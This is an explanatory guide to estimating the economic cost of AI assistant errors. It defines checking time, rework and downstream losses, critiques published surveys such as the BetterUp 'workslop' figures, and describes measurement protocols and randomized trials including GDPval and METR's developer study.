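# How to estimate the economic cost of errors made by AI assistants

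## What counts as the cost of an AI error, and compared with what

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that drafts text, code, analysis or answers, or carries out tasks, for a person or firm. Assistants sometimes misstate a figure, invent a citation, leave an allergy out of a medical note or write code that fails on an untested case. These errors cost money because people spend working hours looking for and fixing them, and because the ones nobody catches do damage later. Firms want to know how much errors cost when they decide whether to buy an assistant and how closely to supervise it, and regulators and insurers want to know for their own reasons. Several dollar figures for the total are in circulation, but few can be traced to a measurement.

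The cost of AI errors is hard to estimate partly because the phrase can mean several quantities, which differ in size and sometimes in sign. Cybercrime research has had the same problem for longer. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world in a year. Current figures run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and they suspect that much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "cybercrime".

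### From a wrong draft to a loss

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, gives the example of an analyst who asks an assistant for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. The draft arrives quickly and reads well, but two of its figures are wrong.

The first cost of AI errors is checking time, the working time people spend looking for mistakes in an assistant's output, which the employer pays for through wages. People spend this time on good drafts as well as bad ones because they cannot tell them apart without checking. A firm whose assistant rarely errs may therefore still spend a great deal on dealing with errors, nearly all of it on checking output that has no mistakes.

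If the analyst finds the wrong figures, the cost includes rework, which is the time it takes to repair or redo faulty output. Replacing two misread numbers takes a few minutes, but the analyst may have to discard an analysis that rests on the wrong question. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) first assume that a worker who catches an error redoes the whole task, then relax this assumption with a factor between zero and one, because people can often salvage part of a faulty essay or report. Checkers also lose time to false alarms and to "repairing" things that were right.

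Lijo's other analyst reads the draft, likes it and hands it over after six minutes, while the careful one took thirty-four. The careless analyst saved far more time on the task, but the two wrong figures are now escaped errors, meaning mistakes still present when the work leaves the worker's hands. Whatever they go on to cost is downstream loss, which Lijo says falls on "someone, often someone else". That may be a colleague who spends an afternoon finding out why two spreadsheets disagree, a client who bids too much for a company or, if the brief feeds a public document, people who have never heard of the firm or its software. Many wrong figures cost nothing because no one opens the documents again, and an accurate average has to include those zeros.

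### Gross, excess and avoidable cost

The three pieces of that story add up to the gross error cost:

*Gross error cost = checking time + rework + downstream losses, on work done with AI*

It makes no comparison with anything. It answers the question of how much a firm spends on, and loses to, the errors of its assistants, and it is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate and the easiest to misread. A reader who meets a large gross figure will tend to assume that the money would still be there if the AI were not. Some of it would not, because people make mistakes too, and firms already pay other people to catch them. Partners read the drafts of junior lawyers and programmers review each other's code. The figure that responds to this objection is

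*Excess error cost = gross error cost with AI − the same three costs for the same work without AI*

The counterfactual, or the situation to compare against, is the same work done without AI. Once someone has done a task with an assistant, nobody can observe how it would have gone without one, which is why much of the effort in a good estimate goes into constructing the counterfactual.

The excess can be negative. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference works correctly diagnosed 36%. This compares AI alone with people alone, so it is weak evidence about people who work with AI, but it does show that the human error rate is not zero. Results for assisted work are mixed. Among the published trials that Lijo tabulates, consultants who used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on a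 task chosen because the model handled it badly gave more wrong answers than consultants without it. Physicians who used GPT-4 reasoned better than those without it but took longer over each case. That extra time is also a cost, and it may or may not exceed the losses that better reasoning prevents, so a lower error rate alone does not establish a lower total cost.

Assistants lead people to produce work that they would otherwise not have done, such as a fourth version of a report or a tool for a team of two. Without the assistant, there would have been no errors and no checking, so the whole gross cost of this work counts as excess. An estimator can accept this or restrict the comparison to tasks that people would have done anyway. Neither choice fully solves the problem, but either is defensible if the estimator states it.

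A manager who has already decided to keep the assistant needs neither of these figures so much as a third:

*Avoidable error cost = gross error cost now − gross error cost after a specified improvement*

The improvement has to be something that somebody could do, such as requiring a second person to read every contract or adding a feature that links each number to its source. A comparison with perfection, like the perfect software testing in a 2002 study for the US standards agency NIST, gives an upper limit on savings, not an achievable amount. The formula leaves out the cost of the improvement itself, except for any extra checking time, so a large avoidable cost is not enough on its own to justify acting.

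An assistant can have a negative excess cost and a positive avoidable cost if it makes fewer costly errors than the staff did on their own but still makes many that a cheap check would stop. None of the three formulas includes the time an assistant saves on drafting. A tool with a positive excess error cost can therefore still be worth having, as long as each extra error costs less than the break-even error cost, the cost per error at which the extra errors cancel out the value of the time saved.

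### Whose cost

The private cost of an error is its cost to the party making the estimate, usually the firm that deploys the assistant, while the social cost is its cost to everyone. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use private cost throughout. They define the price of error as the amount the organisation deploying a model would pay to avoid one mistake. That price includes a customer's loss only to the extent that the organisation bears it through a refund, a lawsuit or lost business.

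There is little evidence on how much of the cost of an AI error falls on the organization responsible, but researchers have measured this for medical injuries caused by people. In *Who Pays for Medical Errors*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues (2007) worked out what hospitals and other payers each spent on 465 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care and not by the illness. The cases came from 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado in 1992 and cost an average of $58,766 each, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*. Hospitals bore 22 percent of the total and passed on the rest, according to the paper's abstract, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would have understated the cost by a factor of more than four. The data are old and reflect American liability law, and only 127 of the 465 injuries involved negligence, so the ratio does not carry over to a software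 firm or a bank. But a firm that counted only its own losses would probably still understate the cost of its errors.

Private cost can also fall while the total loss stays the same. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Anderson, Barton and colleagues noted that British banks' reported losses from card fraud dropped after 2008. They suspected that part of the drop came from banks shifting liability to merchants and cardholders. Terms of service that make customers responsible for verifying an assistant's answers would similarly lower a vendor's reported losses.

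If a firm refunds a customer $200 because its assistant gave a wrong answer, the firm loses $200 and the customer gains it. This is a transfer, which uses up no resources. The social cost of the error is the hour both sides spent on the phone, plus whatever the customer lost by acting on the answer. An estimate that adds the refund to the customer's loss counts the same harm twice. In the firm's own accounts, the refund is still an expense.

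The two kinds of money can differ enormously. In the example Anderson and colleagues found most striking, the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out. Measuring only the money changing hands would have missed nearly all of the cost. AI errors could follow the same pattern, with small refunds and many hours of checking.

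Published estimates seldom separate lost resources from transfers of money. Lukosiute and colleagues count stolen money as damage, as victims would, although on a strict social accounting most of it is a transfer to the thief. Their response costs combine lawyers' fees, which pay for work, with fines and compensation, which are transfers. Their table of definitions lists stolen money under both direct and response costs, so an analyst who followed it literally would count the same theft twice. The total may well be right for their purpose, which is to give AI developers a baseline for danger thresholds, but the transfers would have to be removed before anyone used it to measure lost output.

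### Hours, wages and benefits that never arrive

Two of the three parts of the gross cost are measured in hours and the third mostly in money, so adding them up requires a wage. Zellinger and Thomson suggest pricing time lost to waiting in a hospital's note-taking system at $1 a minute, which they equate with a wage of $60 an hour. Their results show that the price put on time can change which model is the better choice. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and so take longer, on difficult mathematics questions. When they left out waiting time, the reasoning models were more economical if a mistake cost more than one cent. When they priced waiting at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10.

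There is also more than one reasonable wage. An employer might use hourly pay, pay plus benefits and overheads, or the value of what the person would otherwise have been doing, which for a fully booked lawyer is closer to the billing rate. Lijo avoids choosing by reporting minutes and dollars in separate columns, on the grounds that the exchange rate between them depends on the setting. A dollar total still needs a wage, and the workable compromise is to state it and publish the hours beside it, so that readers who prefer a different wage can recalculate the total.

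Lost benefits are separate from the cost of errors. If an assistant declines to answer, or a nervous firm bans it, no error occurs and nobody has to repair anything, but the firm loses the help it would have had. Zellinger and Thomson price abstentions separately from errors, and there are good reasons to do the same. An assistant that answers less often tends to make fewer mistakes but also to help less, and a single total would hide that tradeoff.

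Cybercrime researchers disagree about whether to count the equivalent loss. Anderson and colleagues include people's reluctance to use online services among the indirect losses, while Lukosiute and colleagues leave out lost trust because any estimate would depend heavily on subjective judgement. For AI errors, it is cleaner to leave this loss out of the error cost and report it, if at all, as a forgone benefit.

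### What to write down before measuring

Analysts need to write down several choices before they start counting, because once they have seen the results, they could use any of these choices to change the estimate.

An estimate of the cost of AI errors starts with a definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes, and found that the share of notes with at least one flagged problem rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. It also cites a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant items, a rate that counted missing information as a defect only when the omission was major or critical. Neither a strict standard nor a lenient one is wrong. Lijo defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, which is a sensible default for office work, though it makes the error rate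 depend on how fussy the owner is.

The next things to define are the tasks covered and the people who do them. Staff give assistants the jobs they expect them to do well, so an error rate from those jobs will not hold for the firm's other work. There are also two periods to define, the months in which people did the work and the time allowed afterwards for errors to surface. An error in a contract clause drafted in March may cause damage three years later.

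The list should also include the model version, with its settings and instructions. Vendors replace their models several times a year, so a figure for "AI" that doesn't name a version is out of date by an unknown amount. The remaining choices are what to compare against (no AI, an older tool or a better checking rule) and whose losses to count.

US federal agencies work in much the same order. OMB's *Circular No. A-4*, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, gives scope and baseline a chapter each near the front of its 2023 version. There is no correct set of answers, only sets that fit a decision:

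| Decision | Quantity | Compared with | Whose losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an assistant | Excess error cost | The same work without it | The firm's, including refunds and fines |
| Setting a checking rule | Avoidable error cost | The rule now in force | The firm's, and those of customers it answers to |
| Regulating | Excess or avoidable error cost | No AI, or AI under the proposed rule | Everybody's, with transfers left out |
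| Insuring | Downstream losses only | Nothing | Those the policy covers |

The insurer's row differs from the others because an insurer pays a claim whether or not a human would have made the same mistake, and never pays for checking time. It therefore needs a gross figure for one component. A rule for how much to check should depend more on the stakes of the particular task than on the firm's average. Zellinger and Thomson guess that a mistake in a medical note costs over $100 and one in an online shop's search results perhaps $1. A model with the same error rate in both settings would need careful review in the hospital and hardly any in the shop.

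A buyer and a regulator can disagree about whether an AI assistant needs more checking, even if both calculate correctly, because the buyer counts private cost and the regulator counts social cost. Anderson and colleagues write of cybercrime that a company may invest in protection as far as this cuts its own direct losses, whereas a government might keep spending as long as each extra unit of spending reduces direct and indirect losses combined by at least as much.

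### Samples, intervals and trials

No firm can grade everything its assistants produce, so it grades a sample and infers the rest. A different sample would have given a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval indicates how much estimates vary between samples. If someone drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Larger samples give narrower intervals, but halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases.

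A large composite estimate can have a very wide interval. Lukosiute and colleagues put the global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that data this poor could not directly show an increase due to AI, even though a 20% increase would come to $100 billion a year. A standard interval also covers only sampling error. If the graders overlook half the errors, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

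Comparing work done with and without an AI assistant needs a randomized trial, in which chance decides which tasks or workers get the AI. Without one, if a firm finds fewer errors in the work of staff who use an assistant, the assistant may be the reason, or better workers may have adopted it sooner, or people may have used it only for easy jobs. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in worker skill and task difficulty, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. To compare errors as well as speed, researchers also need a blind audit, in which independent graders mark the finished work without knowing whether AI was used.

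A trial can show how much an assistant cut errors on average across the tasks studied. But each task is normally done only once, with the AI or without it, so, as Lijo points out, the effect on any single task stays unknown. The average also describes only the tasks, workers and model version in the trial. Extending it to other work requires judgement, which no interval accounts for.

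## Measuring the time spent checking and redoing AI work

Firms rarely record the time their staff spend checking and redoing AI work. A timesheet shows the client and perhaps the project, but not the twenty minutes an accountant spent comparing an AI-drafted schedule with the ledger. Someone has to reconstruct that time, and the result depends heavily on the method.

Checking is also hard to time because it has no obvious end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026) that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but a person verifying a draft does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Fahn and Li point out that length and polish used to be a rough sign of effort, so weak work was fairly easy to spot. Language models produce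 tidy prose whether or not the content is sound, so readers can no longer judge by appearance and have to read more closely.

### Five ways to time it

The cheapest method is a recall survey, which asks people how many hours they spent on a task last week or last month. A ten-minute questionnaire for 100 people takes about 17 hours of staff time. The answers depend on memory, though. People remember losing an afternoon to a bad spreadsheet but forget forty quick looks at drafts that turned out fine, and they count memorable events from six weeks ago as part of "the past month". They can also be badly wrong about their own speed. Lijo notes that the developers in one trial misjudged AI's effect on it by about 40 percentage points. The question "How many hours did you lose to AI mistakes?" presupposes a loss. A better question asks about the last piece of work the person did with an assistant,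 how long it took from draft to hand-over, and what they did in that time.

In a daily diary, people write down what they did in each half-hour of the day. If 100 people each spend ten minutes a day on it for two working weeks, the diary takes about 167 hours in total. The entries have to fit into the day, so a diary avoids the impossible totals that recall surveys allow. But half-hour blocks are too long to capture a three-minute check, and people who fall behind fill in the whole week on Friday, so their entries rely on memory just as a recall survey does.

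Random prompts rely very little on memory. People are asked at unpredictable moments, by phone or computer, what they are doing right then, and the share of answers naming an activity estimates the share of time spent on it. If 8% of answers are "checking something an AI assistant produced", checking takes about 8% of working time, or 3.2 hours of a 40-hour week. Answering five prompts a day at half a minute each takes 100 people about 42 hours in total over two working weeks. However, people tend to ignore prompts when they are concentrating, and hard checking takes concentration, so the method probably misses some checking time. It also doesn't measure how long a particular case took, such as nine hours to repair one bad contract.

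Screen recordings show the actual sequence of events, including checks that workers would not think to mention. They are expensive to analyze, because recording one eight-hour day for each of 100 people produces 800 hours of video, which a coder needs 800 hours to watch at normal speed. Recording also raises privacy problems that many firms cannot resolve, and people who know they will be watched may check more carefully than usual. Even with a perfect recording, the coder has to guess whether a person looking at a page is checking it, reading it for the first time or thinking about something else.

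Tool logs record the times of requests, responses, edits and test runs. Once logging is set up, adding a worker costs almost nothing, and the log can run for a year. But logs don't show what a worker does between events. If an assistant returns a draft at 10:02 and the worker's next action comes at 10:19, those 17 minutes may be checking, a phone call or a different job. Analysts usually pick a cut-off and treat longer gaps as absence, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. Logs also miss checking done outside the tool, such as opening the original filing or asking a colleague. And a person who supervises three AI agents at once for 40 minutes can generate three 40-minute logs, which add up to two hours.

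In diaries, prompts and surveys, people may also label their time differently than an analyst would. Someone who runs the tests, or asks a second model the same question to see whether the answers agree, is checking, but may well call it "coding" or "using AI". It helps to ask people what they did (did you open a source document? did you ask again because the answer looked wrong?) and let the analyst assign the category.

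### The workslop survey

The best-known figure for time lost to poor AI work comes from a recall survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, September 2025) reported the survey and introduced the magazine's readers to the word "workslop", meaning AI-generated material that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

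BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Forty percent had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work they received, and recipients spent 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each case. BetterUp converted this time into a cost of $186 a month per recipient, and then into $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people.

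BetterUp's two figures, $186 a month and $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people, are consistent only if $186 is the cost per *affected* worker. $186 × 12 months × 10,000 people is $22.3 million, but only 40% of workers are affected, and 40% of $22.3 million is $8.9 million. (Reaching $9 million takes a share of 40.3%, so BetterUp probably rounded the share down.) Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 a month per worker. BetterUp's brief does say "per affected employee", but a graphic in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* labels the same $186 "monthly cost per employee", and the press followed the graphic. Coacci (2025), in Fortune's *These 2 kinds of employees are emerging in the AI-generated ‘workslop’ era*, gives $186 per employee per month and $9 million for 10,000 people in consecutive sentences. By June 2026 the size of the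 firm was missing too. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* puts the cost to companies at "$9M a year in rework".

The $186 also has to be the product of a number of cases, the time per case and a wage. BetterUp's brief gives only the time, but each possible number of cases implies a wage. It also implies how much work an affected person receives in a month, if 15.4% of it is workslop:

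| Cases a month per affected worker | Implied hourly wage | Implied annual pay (2,080 hours) | Implied pieces of work received a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $200,000 | 6 or 7 |
| 2 | $48 | $100,000 | 13 |
| 3 | $32 | $67,000 | 19 or 20 |
| 4 | $24 | $50,000 | 26 |

These estimates are rough, because an average of individual costs can differ from the product of the averages. At ordinary office pay, they imply two or three cases a month, so the typical affected worker would receive 13 to 20 pieces of work a month. That total is plausible if only reports and slide decks count, but not if emails do, and BetterUp's description of workslop includes emails. Perhaps respondents were thinking of emails when they estimated the percentage and of reports when they estimated the hours. The dollar figure is modest, since $74 buys about an hour and a half at $48 an hour, which is under 1% of a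 working month.

The larger omission is a comparison with the time people spent sorting out colleagues' vague memos before 2022. The survey asked recipients about work they believed came from an AI, though they often cannot know whether it did. The published figure counts all the time they spent on that work as lost, so it measures gross downstream loss rather than the increase due to AI.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives a slightly different average of 1 hour 51 minutes per case, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. This could mean that recipients would have needed 91 minutes to deal with a version made by hand, in which case only 20 of the 111 minutes are due to the AI. It could also mean that the sender would have needed 91 minutes to do the job properly, in which case the firm loses 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent on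 the AI version. Either way, the extra time caused by the AI is probably much closer to 20 minutes than to 111. On the first reading, the $8.9 million shrinks to about $1.6 million. I would not rely on that number either, since it rests on people's guesses about work that never happened, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on ignoring the time people would have spent without AI.

That page also gives the sample size as 1,004 in its text and 1,150 under its chart. These discrepancies barely affect the result, but they make it hard to know which respondents each average is based on.

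If the questionnaire used BetterUp's definition of workslop, content that "masquerades as good work", then the question presupposed that the work was bad. BetterUp also sells a remedy. Its brief attributes workslop to a lack of trust and the wrong mindset, says that neither trust nor the right mindset "comes from a better AI tool", and closes by recommending BetterUp's own platform. That does not make the survey wrong, but it may explain why the brief calls $9 million a floor when the missing comparison suggests that the figure could easily be too high. Headlines went further. Two days after the original article, Axios published *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), although the survey had measured recalled hours, not output.

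BetterUp and Stanford have since surveyed more people. BetterUp's *Workslop*, a summary for Canadian managers, covers nearly 2,300 full-time workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK between September 2025 and March 2026. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. Respondents again estimated that repairs took about two hours. One in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated work their colleagues sent was unhelpful or low-quality.

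The increase from 40% to 44% is not evidence of a trend. The two samples come from different countries, and if about a third of the 2,300 were Canadian, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points. The new cost, more than C$12 million a year for 10,000 people, may not be a new estimate, since it is close to the old $9 million converted to Canadian dollars.

### What users report about their own checking

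The workslop survey covers people who receive other people's AI output, while *The Work AI Index 2026* covers the work involved in using AI oneself. In December 2025 and January 2026, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half in the US and the rest split between the UK and Australia. Respondents reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what the report calls "botsitting", and said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week.

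Only part of the 6.4 hours belongs in an estimate of the cost of errors:

| Activity | Hours a week | An error cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 | No, this is part of using the tool |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Yes, checking time |
| Debugging, including asking again | 1.7 | Mostly, as rework |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Partly |

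That leaves at most 4.1 hours, which still includes some prompting to improve drafts that were already adequate, and that is ordinary work. Respondents also said that 36% of their AI sessions fail and need a full restart or substantial rework. That rate is high, but it again depends on what each person counts as failure.

On these answers, the net saving could be anywhere from 4.6 to 11 hours. Subtracting the 6.4 hours spent supervising AI from the 11 hours it reportedly saves gives 4.6. But respondents may have already allowed for supervision when they estimated the time saved, in which case the subtraction counts those hours twice. The range also doesn't correct for respondents overestimating how much time AI saves.

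The report also acknowledges that faulty memory and the wish to look good can distort its survey answers, and that its sample leans towards senior people, technology firms and heavy users of AI. Glean, which published the report, sells a workplace AI platform, and the largest item in the total, supplying context, is a problem such platforms are designed to solve. However, respondents who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent a larger share of their AI time on botsitting (40%) than those who reported little gain (33%). Time spent checking can be worthwhile, and a manager who tries to minimize it may get more escaped errors.

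Tech.co's *What Is the AI Rework Tax?*, updated in June 2026, reports that rework takes up 26% of the time businesses estimate AI saves them. In the Work AI Index, the 4.1 hours of checking and repair would be 37% of the estimated 11 hours saved, and all 6.4 hours would be 58%. The three percentages differ partly because they have different numerators. Each also depends on an estimate of time saved, so a firm that overestimates its savings will get a misleadingly low percentage from the same number of wasted hours.

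Multiplying any of these figures by a whole country's workforce would overstate the total. In Hinds and colleagues' sample, 87% of workers used AI, but Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026 in which half used it at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily. Applying 6.4 hours to every employee would assign most of a working day to people who rarely or never use AI.

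### How review limits the time saved

Logged times are better evidence than remembered ones, and OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a well-documented set. It collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For the 220 public tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review.

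The paper then works out how long a job takes if an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough:

*Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × time to do it by hand*

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the study appeared, needed about 4.5 minutes for a draft, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Taking that 39% as the acceptance rate gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, the speedup rises to 1.39 times.

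Both results assume that a rejected draft is worthless, an assumption Lijo drops. If every rejected draft were trivial to fix, the job would take only 113.5 minutes and the speedup would be 3.56. The true speedup for this workflow is between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how long repairs take. Improving GPT-5's accuracy could not raise it above 3.56 as long as an expert still spent 109 minutes on each review, and even instant drafting would raise that limit only to 3.7. Under the formula, an expert gains time only if the acceptance rate exceeds the ratio of drafting and review time to unaided working time, which is 28% here. GPT-4o, an older model, had an acceptance rate of 12.5%, so using it slowed the expert down.

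These estimates rest on uncertain inputs. The experts reported how long a task took and other reviewers corrected their figures, giving the 404 minutes, while monitoring software recorded the 109 minutes of review. The paper's table of task characteristics gives a higher mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the ceiling to 5.0. The review time comes from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work and writing out their reasons. Someone checking a single draft might need less time, or much more if their name will be on the work.

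Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they left out the review of human work, which is common in these jobs, so they count the gross cost of review rather than the excess cost. If a supervisor would have spent the same 109 minutes on an expert's draft, the range becomes 1.20 to 4.5. They do not price catastrophic mistakes, and they assume every review is perfect.

Models have since become much better, and review has become a larger share of the job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in a conference poster on *GDPval*, report that the top model matches or beats the experts on roughly 74% of tasks. This rate counts ties, so it isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's 39%, but a draft as good as an expert's own is presumably acceptable. Putting 74% into the formula and keeping everything else the same gives a speedup of 1.85. Review now takes half of the remaining 218 minutes, against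 30% with GPT-5, and the maximum possible speedup is unchanged.

Lijo's model gives a reason to expect review time to fall much more slowly than error rates as AI drafts improve, until it reaches zero. The model assumes that each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding a mistake that is still there, so the sensible amount of checking grows with the logarithm of the draft's error rate. If a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, cutting the error rate from 30% to 3% removes only about 11.5 minutes of checking, and so does cutting it from 10% to 1%. Below some error rate, which depends on the stakes, checking is no longer worthwhile. This is theory, and people may behave otherwise.

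*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. It uses records of experts who did the GDPval tasks in an ordinary chat window with two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The records cover each turn of the conversation, separate the expert's active time from waiting, and include review and correction. Experts with AI spent about 23% less time on average than experts without it, a speedup of 1.3. That is near the bottom of Lijo's range and well below what the poster's acceptance rate would suggest. It still contradicts the headline claim of Wilkins's article that errors erase all of the gains.

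Quality did not obviously suffer. According to an automated grader, another AI system matched the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched the unassisted experts' work. But different people worked in each condition, so some of the gap in both time and quality may reflect differences between them. The 23% also depends on weights that Zeinali and colleagues chose to reflect the size of each sector, and the assisted expert was slower on some individual tasks.

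### A protocol for one firm

A firm can get a decent estimate of the time its own staff spend checking and redoing AI work in about six weeks, mostly by combining cheap measurement methods and using an expensive one to correct them.

*Whom to measure.* Draw names at random from the payroll, within each type of job, and include people who never use AI. They receive other people's AI output, and their repair time is part of the cost. Volunteers are a poor substitute because they are disproportionately enthusiasts and people with a grievance. The number of people matters more than the number of observations for each. Suppose 50 workers answer 50 random prompts each, and 8% of the 2,500 answers report checking. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin would be about 25 minutes a week either way. But one person's answers resemble each other, and the usual correction multiplies the variance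 by

*1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers*

With a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows to 47 minutes. Asking 250 workers ten questions each also produces 2,500 answers, but with a margin of 31 minutes. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot can estimate the actual value.

*What to log.* Everybody in the sample answers random prompts for two ordinary working weeks, avoiding the year-end close or a product launch. Each answer gets one of these codes, whether or not the work involves AI:

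| Code | Includes | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Producing | Writing, prompting, supplying files | Not an error cost |
| Waiting | Time idle while a tool runs | Not an error cost |
| Checking | Opening sources, running tests, asking a colleague or a second model whether something is right | Checking time |
| Repairing before hand-over | Fixing a mistake, asking again because the output was wrong, starting over | Rework |
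| Repairing after hand-over | Anyone's time on a mistake in delivered work | Downstream loss |
| Improving | Changing something that was already correct | Not an error cost |

The prompts should also ask whether an AI assistant contributed to the work. Logging the same codes for work done without AI gives a baseline for ordinary checking and repair, though a rough one, because jobs are not randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tool logs collected in the background over the same two weeks show which model produced each output.

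Random prompts will miss most of the expensive cases, so anyone who repairs delivered work adds a line to a shared list with the document, the time spent and who did the repair. The list stays open for four more weeks because colleagues and clients find mistakes late. In the developer trial that Lijo reanalysed, fixing code after a reviewer had seen it took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without. The difference could be due to chance, but a study that stops timing at hand-over cannot detect it.

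To correct the labels, the firm can ask ten or fifteen people to agree to a day of screen recording and have two coders label some of the same recordings independently. If the coders cannot agree on what is checking and what is reading, the firm should merge the two codes and publish a range. If they find 54 minutes of checking where the same people's prompts imply 40, the firm can multiply everybody's estimate by 1.35. It should publish both the original and corrected estimates, since a correction based on fifteen people is itself uncertain. This is the expensive part, because fifteen people produce 120 hours of video.

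To avoid counting time twice, researchers give each minute of a person's day one code, for whatever had most of their attention. An hour spent checking a draft during a meeting counts as one hour, and 40 minutes spent supervising three agents counts as 40 minutes. A one-hour meeting of four people about a wrong figure counts as four person-hours. The repair list needs a document name so that the sender's and recipient's accounts of the same incident can be combined into one entry. Any repair that appears both in the list and in the prompts should be counted from only one of them.

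If a firm times whole tasks from request to hand-over, the result already includes any checking and rework done up to that point. Adding that time again as a separate cost makes AI look worse than it is. Lijo withdrew one of his earlier measures for this reason. It had counted a complete redo for every faulty draft, on top of completion times that already included the workers' rework.

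## Randomized trials of work with and without AI

Two weeks of random prompts can show a firm how long its staff spend checking and repairing AI work, but not how the same jobs would have gone without AI. A randomized trial can estimate how long they would have taken by hand and how many mistakes they would have contained.

The best-documented trial of this kind comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date, but the trial's design is still worth studying, as is METR's failed attempt to repeat the trial.

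### Assigning and timing the work

A trial can randomize access to AI by task or by worker. If it randomizes by task, every worker does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out and a small group can give a usable answer. But one task may then affect the next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had AI help for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If professionals react the same way, a task done without AI right after an assisted one takes longer than it otherwise would, and the trial overstates the benefit of AI.

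Randomly assigning each worker to use AI or not avoids having workers switch between the two, but it needs many more people because some work much faster than others. Large companies have enough workers for this. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites three company trials, with 4,867 developers in total, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. For measuring errors, it may be better to assign whole teams. Otherwise, someone in the group without AI could lose an afternoon to errors in a colleague's AI-written spreadsheet, and that lost time would count against working without AI.

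Researchers also have to decide who picks the tasks. If everyone attempts the same task, grading is easy, but the task may not resemble real work. In an early trial of GitHub's Copilot, a code-completion assistant, developers who had it finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was to write a very basic web server, which had probably appeared many times in language models' training data. Real tasks avoid this problem, but researchers then have to settle the list of tasks before randomizing. Otherwise the AI can change what counts as a task, for instance because people split their work into smaller pieces.

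The same problem affects trials that count output. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take when AI was allowed. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. Researchers have not agreed on an alternative. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five.

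Researchers can account for quality in a trial by timing the work until it meets a set standard, or by stopping it after a fixed number of hours and comparing the results. Both methods compare speed fairly, but estimating the cost of errors also requires a blind audit of the finished work from both arms (the tasks done with AI and those done without).

### METR's trial of early 2025

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects with strict standards for accepting new work. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

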